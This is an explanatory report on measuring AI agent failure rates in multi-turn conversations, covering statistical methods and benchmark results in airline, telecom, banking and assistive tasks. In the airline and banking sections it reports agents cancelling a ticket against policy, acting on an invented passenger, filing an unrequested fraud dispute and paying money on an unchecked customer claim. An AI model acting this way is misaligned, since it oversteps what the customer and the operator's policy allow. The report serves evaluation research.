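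Zhao also tested whether the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the shared first steps in all four experiments, which used two open models. Longer lists in the prompt explained much of the drop. The tasks were synthetic, but the result is a good reason not to extrapolate a risk measured over ten turns to a forty-turn conversation.

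### Runs that stop early

A run that stops after five turns without a failure contains no information about turn six. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers apply when patients leave a study before it ends, uses such runs for as long as they last. For each turn $t$, let $n_t$ be the number of runs still going without a failure and $d_t$ the number that fail in that turn. The estimated risk is $h_t = d_t/n_t$, and the estimated probability of getting through $T$ turns is

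$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It allows the risk to change from turn to turn, and gives $(1-h)^T$ if the risk is constant.

Suppose that ten of 100 conversations fail in the first five turns. A server fault then ends 40 others, and ten of the remaining 50 fail in the next five turns. Counting the interrupted conversations as successes gives a failure rate of 20%, and dropping them gives 33%. The survival estimate is $1 - 0.9 \times 0.8$, or 28%, because it uses the interrupted conversations as evidence about the first five turns only.

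Statisticians call these interrupted runs censored. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies the method to conversations in which a user challenges a correct answer up to eight times. It treats a run as censored if the system still gives the correct answer after the eighth challenge, since a ninth might have changed the answer. It leaves out conversations that began with a wrong answer, so its rates describe only how often systems abandon correct ones. Bogdanov and colleagues also report the area under the survival curve, which shows that an agent lasted an average of 16.47 steps within the limit of 20.

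The method assumes that runs which stop early would have faced the same risk of failure as those that continue. This is plausible when a server fault ends the run, but not when a customer hangs up because the conversation is going badly. It is also wrong to treat a completed task as censored. If those 40 customers had left at turn five because the agent had solved their problem, there would be no later failure to estimate, and 20% would be the correct rate.

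### How certain is the rate?

Many published rates are based on little data. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that researchers too often base a success rate on a single run per task and rarely state the number of runs. Each of the 26 entries on *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, is based on one run. The top two score 56% and the next two 54%, a difference of one task out of 50. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically lies from the true value, is about seven percentage points for a score of 56% on 50 tasks.

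Extra runs help less than one might expect, because runs of the same task are not independent evidence about how the system handles other tasks. With $M$ tasks and $n$ runs of each, the standard error (SE) of the average success rate follows from

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{w}{Mn},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the success probabilities between tasks and $w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$. More runs reduce only the second term. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out a case in which difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Four runs per task instead of one halve the squared standard error, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

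Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating all 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. Using the smaller figure would make many chance differences look real. For the system's performance on those 20 tasks alone, the uncertainty is about 2.0 points, because the choice of tasks no longer matters. Researchers should say whether their interval applies only to the tasks tested or to tasks more generally. Miller found that in real reading comprehension data, where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was up to three times the one calculated by treating questions as independent.

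A simple way to get a confidence interval is to resample tasks. The researcher draws $M$ tasks at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each drawn task together, and recalculates the failure rate. The researcher repeats this many times, for example 10,000, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same procedure works for pass^k. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions this way because several of its prompts are paraphrases of one question.

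When each person has several conversations, as in ChatBench, the researcher should resample people. If many people also work on the same tasks, the analysis should account for variation between people and between tasks. A mixed model, which is a regression with separate random terms for people and tasks, can do this. The US standards agency NIST tested mixed models on results from 22 language models and found that they quantified uncertainty more efficiently than methods without a regression.

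If a system never fails during testing, resampling gives an interval from zero to zero, even though a system with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of getting through 100 independent runs without a failure. Resampling also doesn't account for errors that affect every run, such as a grader that consistently misreads a rule.

### Comparing systems and combining tasks

When two systems attempt the same tasks, researchers should analyse the difference on each task. Suppose that, with one run per task, system A fails 30 of 100 tasks and system B fails 24. Both fail 22 tasks, A alone fails eight, and B alone fails two. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives the six-point difference a standard error of 6.3 points. Comparing the systems task by task reduces it to 3.1 points, because tasks that are hard for both systems cancel out. Even so, if the systems were equally good, the ten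 tasks that only one of them failed would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time.

Pairing still works when the simulated customer says different things to each system, as long as the task is the same. Pairing can also be combined with repeated runs. For a programming test with 164 questions, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired difference at about 4%, or 1–2% after averaging over repeated answers.

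When a benchmark has task groups of different sizes, the way they are weighted can change which system has the lower failure rate. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Suppose system A fails 20% of the retail tasks and 50% of the airline tasks, while system B fails 28% and 40%. A has the lower failure rate if every task counts equally (29% against 32%), but B does if the two groups count equally (34% against 35%).

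Giving each group of tasks equal weight keeps the largest group from dominating the overall failure rate, and *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* uses equal weights for this reason. But this also gives each task in a small group more influence, which makes the overall rate noisier. For a company choosing a system, the best weight for each group is the share of its customers' requests that fall in that group. Benchmark designers can't know these shares, so they should publish the failure rate for each group.

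### Missing and crashed runs

Some runs never produce a verdict because a server fails, a program crashes or the grader returns unreadable output. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts such system errors as failures. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* treats requests that did not finish as missing data. It planned 3,135 comparisons between a request given all at once and the same request given in pieces, and obtained valid scores for both versions in 2,989.

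The missing comparisons make up 4.7% of the total. If the same share of runs were missing from a failure rate, assuming they all failed would give a rate 4.7 percentage points higher than assuming none did. Two systems whose rates differ by less than this could swap ranks depending on how the missing runs would have turned out.

How researchers count a crash should depend on its cause. If the crash came from a fault at the company hosting the benchmark, they can repeat the run, because the fault isn't evidence about the system. If the system caused the crash, for instance by sending an endless series of tool calls, they should count the run as a failure, since a customer would have got no help either. Researchers should set this rule before they see the results and apply it to every system. Repeating only the runs that went badly would turn the success rate into something closer to pass@k,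 the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

### What to report

In its *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, asks evaluators to document the number of trials, the metric and the way they combine results, and to report uncertainty. For a failure rate from conversations to be comparable with another, a report needs at least the following:

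- the unit, the rule for failure, and the number of failed and total units
- the number of tasks, runs per task and users, and how many conversations each user had
- the typical number of turns, the turn limit, and how many runs reached it
- for pass^k or pass@k, the values of $k$ and $n$ and the estimator
- the failure rate and weight of each task group
- a confidence interval, with the unit that the researchers resampled
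- for a comparison of systems, the paired difference and its interval
- the number of missing, crashed and repeated runs, and how the researchers counted them
- the versions and settings of the system, the simulated user and the grader

The core of this fits into a few lines, as in this example for an invented system: "We ran the system eight times on each of 115 retail tasks. It failed in 221 of 920 runs (24%; 95% interval 19 to 30%, from resampling tasks). The unbiased estimate of pass^4 was 52%. The median run had 11 turns. Fourteen runs reached the 30-turn limit and nine crashed, and all of these count as failures." Readers can calculate from these figures that the failure rate would be 23% without the crashed runs.

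Researchers can make comparison easier by publishing a file with one line per run that lists the task, the user, the verdict, the number of turns and the reason the run ended. Others can then recalculate the rate per run, task or user, with whatever weights they need. To calculate a rate per turn, they also need the file to record which replies were faulty.

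## How often do AI agents fail at tasks done with a simulated customer?

In 2026, the best agents failed in about 1% of runs on simulated phone support, 20% on airline bookings and half on banking. All three sets of tasks come from τ-bench and its successors. The banking tasks are probably the hardest because the agent has to find most of the rules and some of its tools by itself.

### Airline bookings

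In one airline task, a customer wants to downgrade five business-class reservations to economy and know the total saving. As in every τ-bench task, the agent works from a policy document and cannot see the customer's instruction. It has six tools for looking things up and six for changing the database. It must make five changes and report a saving of $23,553.

The agent passes only if it leaves the database in the same state as a reference solution would and its messages contain the text "23553". In one run on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench: Airline* leaderboard (2026), GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, made all five changes correctly but scored zero because it quoted a saving of $14,965, which it had calculated from only some of the fares. An agent that quoted the unrounded amount, $23,552.50, would also fail.

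When Yao and colleagues introduced τ-bench in 2024, even strong agents such as GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 in retail was below 25%. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models from many developers, now runs the airline tasks continuously, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the simulated customer. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 had the lowest failure rate, at 20.0%. In *tau2 bench airline*, a copy of OpenRouter's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 fails 20.8% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 21.3%.

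The top of this ranking is weak evidence of which model is best. GPT-5.1 is about a year older than Gemini 4 Argon, and 39 of the 141 entries have failure rates between 20% and 25%. OpenRouter mainly uses the test to compare the companies that host a model, because the same model can score differently on different hosts.

Some of the remaining failures may be due to flaws in the benchmark. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks lists known problems in 24 of the 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed 17.9% of the time on the cleaned set of 26, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google's models.

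The failed runs that OpenRouter describes in detail come from small, older models, so they show kinds of failure but not how common each is today. GPT-4o mini cancelled a basic economy ticket against policy and promised a $208 refund, but correctly refused in another run of the same task. Llama 3.1 8B began a task by trying to change a reservation that the customer had never mentioned, for an invented passenger called John Doe. It later sent a request to remove a passenger and repeated it four more times after receiving an error. In a third task, GPT-4o mini split a payment into amounts that did not add up to the ticket price. It repeated the rejected booking dozens of times, until the run reached its 200-step limit and scored zero.

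### Phone support

In an airline task, the agent can make every change itself once it knows what the customer wants. In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, some of the controls are on the customer's phone. Barres and colleagues gave the agent 13 tools for the phone company's records and gave the simulated customer 30 tools for the phone. If roaming is switched off in the company's system, the agent can turn it on. If the phone is in airplane mode, the agent has to ask the customer to check the status bar and change the setting.

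Barres and colleagues built these tasks from separate faults, so they could easily make harder tasks by adding faults and did not have to write every task by hand. Each fault has a function that causes it, the tool calls that repair it, and a condition that is true once the repair has worked. For example, one function turns airplane mode on, and the repair turns it off. Combining 15 groups of faults gave 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers selected 114. A program confirmed that the listed repairs solve each task and that the problem persists until all of them are complete.

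Barres and colleagues also tested how much harder the customer makes the tasks. In one condition, there was no customer, and the agent controlled all the tools, including those on the phone. Success rates were about 20 percentage points higher than in the normal condition. Some of the failures therefore came from difficulty in getting the customer to carry out a repair, rather than in working out which repair was needed.

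In June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in 51% of telecom runs, o4-mini in 58% and GPT-4.1 in 66%. Within a year, newer models had failure rates of only 0.7% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 1.1% (GPT-5.4), according to LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom*, a collection of benchmark scores. On 114 tasks, 0.7% is less than one failed task per round of testing, so these scores can no longer show which of the leading models is better. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced the telecom tasks in its main index with the banking tasks from τ-Knowledge.

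### Banking

An airline or telecom agent receives the policy and a list of its tools at the start. τ-Knowledge instead spreads a bank's rules across 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 appear only in the documents, and the agent can't use one until it has found the page that names it. The average task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents, and the longest requires 33 calls.

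The simulated customer follows rules at the points that matter for the task and otherwise improvises. For example, if the agent freezes all three of the customer's debit cards, the customer mentions finding one in a jacket pocket. The agent has to notice that its earlier plan no longer suits the situation.

In March 2026, Shi and colleagues tested six model configurations on the 97 tasks, with GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort as the simulated customer. They varied how the agent could access the documents. The first row of the table gives the average failure rate across all models, and the other rows give the lowest failure rate in each condition.

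| Access to the bank's documents | Model | Failure rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Average of all models | about 98% |
| All 698 documents in the prompt | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | about 88% |
| Keyword search | GPT-5.2 | 75.5% |
| Search by similarity of meaning | GPT-5.2 | 75.3% |
| Command line for browsing the files | GPT-5.2 | 74.5% |
| Exactly the documents the task needs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.3% |

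The last row shows that Claude Opus 4.5 failed in three runs out of five even when it had the right documents and nothing else to distract it. When it had to search, its lowest failure rate was 75.3%, so finding the documents accounts for only about 15 percentage points of that. Giving the agent all the documents at once did not help, because the relevant ones were then among hundreds of others.

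By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reduced the lowest failure rate with search from 74.5% to 62.6%, in tests where each model could choose its own search method. Shi and colleagues also report that pass^4 rose from 9.3% to 20.6%, or from 9 to 20 of the 97 tasks. The 9.3% comes from the model and search method with the best single-run score in March. The same model had already reached 13.4% (13 tasks) with a different search method, so reliability improved somewhat less than the rise from 9.3% suggests.

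At the start of December 2026, the lowest failure rates on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* page were 48.7% for Qwen3.8 Max, 49.3% for Grok 4.6 and 49.5% for Muse Spark 1.3. The three are practically tied, since the benchmark has 97 tasks and each is worth about one percentage point. Part of the improvement since May may come from changes to the test. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted a new version of the banking tasks and new grading models for its index, and reported that scores rose slightly because the grading had become more robust.

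None of these three models is among the strongest available. Artificial Analysis dropped the banking tasks from its main index in September, which probably explains why GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models are missing from the top three. The best current systems may therefore fail less than 48.7% of the time.

### Why agents fail at the bank

Shi and colleagues had language models explain each failed run from March and grouped the explanations. The largest group they describe, about 23% of failures, involved poor searches and unjustified assumptions. In one task, the customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed this meant credit cards and recommended several, although the documents also covered referral bonuses for other accounts. Asking the customer one question would have resolved the ambiguity.

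About 14.5% of failures came from products that affect one another. For example, one customer wanted the savings account with the highest interest rate and was willing to take other products to get it. Some documents advertised a higher rate for customers who also took a particular credit card. Many agents recommended this combination, but another savings account paid more without any bonus.

In about 5% of failures, the agent did things in the wrong order. The bank automatically rejects requests for a higher credit limit while a customer has a disputed transaction pending, so an agent that files the dispute first because the customer asked for it first can cause the credit limit request to be rejected. In another 4%, the agent accepted a claim it could have checked. For example, the agent opened a dispute, and the system reported that the case was still under review. The customer then claimed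 that all the disputes had been approved and asked for the money, and many agents paid it.

These four groups cover a little under half of the failures. The shares are rough because a model wrote the explanations and because a run can fail in more than one way.

Later runs showed two more differences between strong and weak agents. According to Shi and colleagues, the weakest agents searched once at the start and relied on those results throughout the conversation. If the customer mentioned a medical emergency halfway through, these agents did not look for a procedure that might now apply. However, GPT-5.5 succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 with fewer searches per task (9.1 compared with 19.4). Its searches were more specific, and it searched again when the customer said something that changed the situation.

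Other agents did everything the customer wanted and then took an extra action. For instance, an agent might order a replacement card correctly but also file a fraud dispute without asking. The run then fails the end-state check, which seems right here because the customer would have a fraud case they never requested and someone at the bank would have to deal with it.

### When the person does all the work

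*InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants for wearable devices such as smart glasses. The assistant sees what the person sees but can only give advice. The person therefore carries out every physical action, whereas telecom customers carry out a few steps on their phones.

Each of the 120 tasks takes place in a three-dimensional simulation of rooms and objects. In one, a new laboratory worker has to put away 14 bottles of chemicals and clear up broken glass. The assistant receives images from a camera on the simulated person's head and decides whether to give an instruction, stay silent or declare the task finished. A second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the main experiments, plays the person. It turns the assistant's instructions into commands of 36 types, such as grabbing a cup or opening a fridge, and can reply in words. After each action, the simulator updates the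 room and sends new images. A run passes only if every required condition holds at the end, such as the pizza being in the oven or the fridge being closed.

The simulated person completed every task with perfect guidance and none without guidance, which suggests that the failures come from the assistant. But Wang and colleagues instruct the simulated person to follow the assistant's guidance rather than act on its own intentions. In one type of task, the user is about to leave home and has forgotten an open window, which a real person might notice without help. Real people can also misunderstand or ignore good advice, so the benchmark's failure rate could be too high or too low for them. The benchmark mainly measures how often the guidance is good enough for someone who contributes very little.

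In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest failure rate of 12 models, at 58.3%. The others failed between 66.7% and 87.5% of the time. Fable 5.1 failed only 15% of the tasks that required a decision, such as which of two suppliers is cheaper for an order of 40 filters, but it failed 75% of the planning tasks and 80% of those in which it had to guide the person step by step. A decision may depend on one correct judgment, while in a long task the assistant has to keep track of what the person has done and change the plan when something goes wrong.

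Wang and colleagues classified the first error in each failed run. Depending on the model, 70% to 86% of these errors came from misreading the scene or forgetting a change. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly misread the scene, while Kimi K3 forgot changes slightly more often than it misread. When three of the models could write notes for later turns, their success rates rose by 5 to 15 percentage points on finding lost objects and preventing mistakes, but the effects on other types of task were mixed. Each type has only 20 tasks, so a change of five points is a single task.

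Even an assistant that sees and remembers everything can fail to explain what to do. Such failures made up 13.6% of Fable 5.1's first errors. Wang and colleagues argue that communication is critical. They compare Fable 5.1 with GLM 5.3 Flash, which had almost the same average score across nine abilities but was worse at communication, and passed 30.0% of tasks while Fable 5.1 passed 41.7%. But they also found that Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5.1 on communication and passed only 33.3%, which weakens their argument.

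An agent can also pass a task while wasting much of the user's effort. On the tasks for blind and low-vision users that it passed, Fable 5.1 led the person through 6.75 times as many actions as perfect guidance would have required. Those extra actions would matter to someone who has to feel their way around a kitchen with broken glass in it.

To test how the simulated person affects scores, the researchers had four models play both roles in all 16 combinations. Scores changed depending on which model played the person, and all four assistants did best with Gemini 3.1 Pro. As assistants, Fable 5.1 always ranked first and GPT-5.6 last, so the ranking of those two seems more reliable than any particular failure rate.

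### When more help makes things worse

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents fail less when the person is more involved. It varies how much a simulated human, played by GPT-4.1, takes part in the same task. The 397 tasks cover retail, airline and telecom service, coding, research and bargaining, and many are adapted from τ²-bench.

The main experiments compare three levels of human participation. At the lowest level, the agent works alone. At the second, an equal partnership, the human can answer questions, comment on drafts, and approve or forbid risky actions. At the third, the human also volunteers information, which in these experiments meant giving prepared facts at a fixed point in the conversation. The agents were older models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B.

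GPT-4.1 failed 77% of the 397 tasks when it worked alone and 64% when it worked in an equal partnership. The published rates correspond to 90 passes alone and 141 in partnership. They also imply that 73 tasks changed from a failure to a pass, while 22 changed from a pass to a failure. In the airline domain, the partnership passed two tasks that the agent had failed alone but failed four of the five that the agent had passed alone.

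Wu and colleagues ran each task once per condition, and an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, as GPT-4o mini did with the airline cancellation. Some of the 73 rescues and 22 losses would probably have occurred if the researchers had repeated the experiment without a human, but the split is far too uneven to be only chance.

In HAS-Bench's service tasks, an agent working alone has to guess what the customer would have told it. Wu and colleagues therefore used only coding and research tasks for the comparison with the most active human, because the agent has the whole assignment from the start in those tasks. The missing information also explains why the results seem to contradict those from τ²-bench, where removing the customer made the telecom tasks easier. Barres and colleagues gave the solo agent in τ²-bench full control of the phone, so it lost nothing when the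 customer was removed.

In those two domains, volunteering information reduced GPT-4.1's failure rate further, from 48% to 37% in coding and from 33% to 30% in research. Twenty-seven tasks that had failed in the equal partnership now passed, while 13 that had passed now failed. Wu and colleagues attribute the 13 new failures to help that came too early, repeated what the agent already knew or distracted it.

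That explanation is plausible, but the search for a cause began after the failed runs were known. The evidence also differs between the two domains. In coding, 19 tasks went from failure to success with the extra help, and six went from success to failure. If the help made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. In research, eight tasks improved and seven got worse, which is about what random variation would produce. Running each task several times would show which of the 13 newly failed tasks the help really harmed.

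The type of help mattered too. Wu and colleagues sorted the tasks into six kinds of problem and tested each form of participation separately. In five of the six, the best single form did better than all three together, although some differences were small. When a task had requirements that the human had not mentioned, the agent completed 29% of the previously failed tasks if it could only ask questions, and 21% if all three forms were allowed. When a task included an action that needed permission, the agent avoided unauthorized actions in every run if the human could only approve or forbid actions, but in only 51% of runs if the agent could only ask questions.

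An agent can also fail to use the help it has. On the research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 handed in a proposal 87% of the time, but none passed, and the human contributed only 11% of the steps. The agent apparently settled on its own answer too early. When Llama 3.1 8B worked on the coding tasks, the human contributed 41% of the steps, but the agent delivered a result in only 36% of the tasks and passed fewer than 2%, the same as when it worked alone.

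Failure rates also depended on which of a domain's three personalities the researchers gave the simulated human. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, success rates differed between personalities by less than seven percentage points in the service domains, but by 63 points in bargaining.

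## How often do AI systems fail when a request arrives in pieces or changes?

In a 2025 test of 15 language models, scores fell by 39% on average when a simulated user gave a request in pieces instead of all at once. Newer models' scores fall less in similar tests, though most still fall. When the request changes during the conversation, results depend mainly on the kind of change. Recent models pass about 92% of tasks that require keeping track of updated facts, but only about 25% of tasks that require telling the user that a plan no longer makes sense.

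### Cutting up a request

Laban and colleagues split complete requests into pieces, as they did with the snowball question, and call this sharding. They applied it to six tasks: writing Python functions, querying databases, calling software functions, solving school mathematics problems, captioning tables and summarizing sets of documents. A language model split the requests and reworded the pieces as chat messages, and two of the researchers reviewed every set of pieces.

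Each system received the same request in three forms: the original instruction, a list of all the pieces in one message, and one piece per turn. The list contains the same pieces as the conversation but gives them all at once, so it tests whether the rewording alone does any harm. In the conversation, the system may answer after every message, and its best attempt counts. This rule favours the conversation, since a system that gets everything at once has only one attempt.

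Laban and colleagues ran each request ten times in each form. If $S$ is the set of ten scores, from 0 to 100, and $Q_p(S)$ is their $p$th percentile, then

$$\text{aptitude} = Q_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = Q_{90}(S) - Q_{10}(S).$$

Aptitude is roughly how well the system performs in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. The published figures for both are averages over all requests.

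In an example adapted from the paper, a system attempts ten requests ten times each. When it gets everything at once, it always succeeds on nine of them and always fails on the tenth. When the pieces arrive one at a time, its average score falls to 60, which can happen in very different ways:

| | Successes in ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 10 on nine requests, 0 on one | 90 | 90 | 0 |
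| In pieces, lower aptitude | 10 on six requests, 0 on four | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| In pieces, higher unreliability | 6 or 7 on nine requests, 0 on one | 60 | 90 | 90 |

In the second row, the system can no longer do three of the nine tasks. In the third row, it can still do all nine, but not reliably, so a user who starts again has a good chance of success.

When each run is scored pass or fail, aptitude and unreliability change abruptly. Under the usual way of calculating percentiles, a request with two to eight successes in ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, while a request with nine successes has an unreliability of only 10. A large rise in unreliability therefore mostly means that the system now sometimes fails on many requests it used to complete almost every time.

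### How much systems lose

The main experiment covered 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model scored lower on every task when the pieces arrived one at a time. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93% to 46% on database queries and from 97% to 73% on Python functions. The average relative loss was 39%. The paper's introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative loss of 28%, but the results by model and task support the larger figure.

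When the pieces came as a list, models kept 95.1% of their original score. This is partly because Laban and colleagues discarded any request whose list version scored less than 80% of the original, which ruled out a large loss from rewording.

Most of the drop in scores came from bad runs. Averaged over the models, aptitude fell roughly 15%, from about 76 to 65, while the 10th percentile fell from about 53 to 15. Unreliability, the gap between the two, therefore rose 112%, from about 24 points to 50. Even at a temperature of 0, unreliability in these conversations was about 30 points.

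*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* repeated the comparison in 2026 with five models and the benchmark's 627 requests. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 16.4, GPT-4o 19.3, DeepSeek V3.2 21.1 and Qwen3-14B 22.4. The losses were relatively large for every model on function calls and database queries, moderate on captions and smallest on summaries. On Python functions and mathematics, they varied more between models. Grok 4.5 scored highest when it received the whole request at once, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost fewer points.

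GPT-4o is the only model in both studies. It lost about 28 points in the first and 19 in the second, even though the second used the stricter rule of counting only the last answer. Because the same model's losses differ this much, comparing losses across papers is a poor way to measure progress. Comparing models within the second study is more reliable, and there GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

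Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, extended the method to systems that search a collection of documents before each reply. They split 750 questions that require several facts to answer into pieces, and ran 1.5 million conversations to test ten models with seven search methods and without search. Scores fell by 11.7% on average when the system searched with all of the user's messages so far, and by 16.3% when it searched with only the latest one. When it searched with all the messages, unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while aptitude fell by 1.9 points. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores and lost 5.4 points. Gemma 4 31B lost 0.7 points, but its unreliability nearly doubled.

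*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 coding agents, including the strongest, 72 software bugs to fix for a simulated developer. The developer may open with a complaint as vague as "The export looks off" and may blame the wrong part of the program. Automatic tests check the code after every turn. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most bugs in a single turn, 31.9%. GPT-6 Astra had fixed the most by the eighth turn, 81.9%, but still failed on the other 18%.

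Wu and colleagues also calculate a score that rewards speed. An agent that fixes a bug after $k$ of $K$ permitted turns gets $(K+1-k)/K$, and a turn in which it changes no code counts as half a turn. Claude Opus 5 comes first on this measure and GPT-6 Astra fourth, so the best agent depends on how many turns the developer is willing to allow. The main results do not include a test in which the agents get all the information at once, so they cannot show how much gradual delivery reduced performance.

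### Where the loss comes from

Missing information explains little of the performance loss in the original experiment. Laban and colleagues inspected simulated conversations by hand and found that about 96% of the user's messages fully conveyed their piece of the request. Errors in the simulation spoiled about 2% of the conversations.

Rewording matters more when a system uses the messages as search queries. Handa and Azad first measured the effect of rewording the original question as a list, then the effect of delivering the list over several turns. Keyword search lost 11.7 points from the rewording but regained 5.2 over several turns, because each new message triggered another search. Averaged over the seven search methods, rewording lowered scores by about 5.8 points and delivery over several turns raised them by 0.6.

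Delivering a question over several turns still lowered scores. Without any search, it accounted for 1.5 of the 4.0 points that models lost. Even when a system with search had found every relevant passage in both forms of the test, it scored 11.6 points lower in the conversation than with the original question. The extra searches probably hide part of the difficulty that models have in combining facts from different turns.

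Laban and colleagues attribute much of the failure to early guesses. On programming and mathematics tasks, runs scored 30.9 on average when the system first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm of guessing early. A run ends at the first correct answer, so if the researchers measured position against the run's actual length, every first attempt that succeeded counted as late. Also, an attempt can fall in the first fifth only if the run has at least five turns, and longer runs tend to come from more complicated requests.

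Training experiments provide better evidence because they change what the model does. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to hold back in the early turns and then answer in the last turn as they would have answered the complete request. This closed most of the gap. The training changed the final answers as well as the early ones, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from waiting. When Laban and colleagues only warned models that the request would probably be incomplete at first, scores rose by about 1%.

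An early guess can also make later replies worse because it stays in the conversation. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* tested this by taking finished conversations, replacing every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and having the same model write the last reply again. The user's messages stayed the same. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 55.0 to 57.7. Getting the request in pieces had lowered the five models' scores by 18.6 points on average, so removing their earlier replies recovered about a seventh of the loss.

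The average change was small because large gains and losses partly offset each other. The edit raised scores on function calls by 22.3 points and lowered them on Python functions by 13.3. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 14.9 points across all tasks. On the tasks with pass/fail scores, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures. Some of the earlier replies were evidently misleading, while others probably contained work that the model still needed, such as a half-finished program.

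Two checks suggest that the content of the replies matters. Repeating "Acknowledged" until it was as long as the original reply had almost the same effect as using it once, so the benefit did not come from a shorter conversation. A second attempt at the last reply could also succeed by luck, but in 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B that had gone badly, replacing the replies with "Acknowledged" scored 35.8 points higher than a second attempt that kept the original replies.

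When one-word replies replaced the models' own earlier replies, the models still scored roughly 16 points lower than when they got everything at once, although the input contained all the user's messages. Something else about the format must therefore cause much of the loss. The replacement may contribute, because a series of one-word replies is a poor example for a model to continue.

Tests on real conversations also suggest that earlier replies can both help and harm later answers. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took logs of people's chats with AI systems and had four models answer again with parts of the history missing. Quality fell modestly when all earlier replies were removed, but when one-sentence summaries replaced them, the answers were often as good as with the full text, or better. In one chat, the user asked for code for one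 method of displaying data and later switched to another. The model carried over a setting that suited only the first method, but it wrote correct code when its earlier reply was removed.

Huang and colleagues also found that 36.4% of user messages in these chats needed no earlier context. In sharding, by contrast, every message adds to the same request. The 39% loss is therefore an estimate of how much worse systems get in that type of conversation, not in conversations generally.

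### Requests that change along the way

Sharding gradually reveals a fixed request, whereas in *EvoGenUI-Bench* (2026) the user keeps asking for changes to an interface the model has built, with five requests per task. Claude Opus 4.7 satisfied 74.9% of individual requests but all five in only 37.3% of runs. If its failures had been independent, it would have satisfied all five in about 24% of runs, so its failures were concentrated in certain runs. On average, the models satisfied 42.7% of individual requests and all five in 11.8% of runs.

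TurnFlow, by Chen and colleagues, distinguishes five kinds of difficulty. A simulated user reveals facts over several messages and then asks a final question. Nine models passed between 42.9% (Qwen3.6-27B) and 59.6% (Kimi K3) of the 490 scenarios. Pass rates shifted somewhat when the researchers replayed or fixed the user's messages instead of letting the user react to the model's replies.

| What the system must do | Example | Lowest and highest pass rate | Average |
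|---|---|---|---|
| Keep track of changed facts | One dinner guest can eat dairy again and another cancels | 87–96% | 92% |
| Combine constraints | The user is tempted by a camera that costs more than the stated maximum | 49–79% | 57% |
| Set aside a preference | A user who prefers spreadsheets needs a live dashboard for one report | 48–73% | 57% |
| Notice that a project has grown too large | A gym's simple booking page acquires payments, subscriptions and analytics | 10–44% | 25% |
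| Return to an unanswered question | The user stops asking whether a business plan is viable and starts to carry it out | 11–54% | 25% |

The rows differ much more than the models' overall scores do. A model listed as OAI-5.5, apparently GPT-5.5, passed 96% of the scenarios about changed facts but 12% of those about an unanswered question. So forgetting what the user said is probably not the main reason for the low scores in the last two rows.

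Chen and colleagues tested whether the conversation itself causes the failures. For each kind of difficulty, they took 64 cases that four models from an earlier version of the evaluation had consistently failed, and rewrote each as a single prompt containing all the user's facts and the final question. They also made single prompts from cases that the models had consistently passed.

| What the system must do | Failures that passed as one prompt | Passes that still passed as one prompt |
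|---|---|---|
| Keep track of changed facts | 81% | 91% |
| Combine constraints | 78% | 92% |
| Set aside a preference | 55% | 73% |
| Notice that a project has grown too large | 34% | 55% |
| Return to an unanswered question | 2% | 14% |

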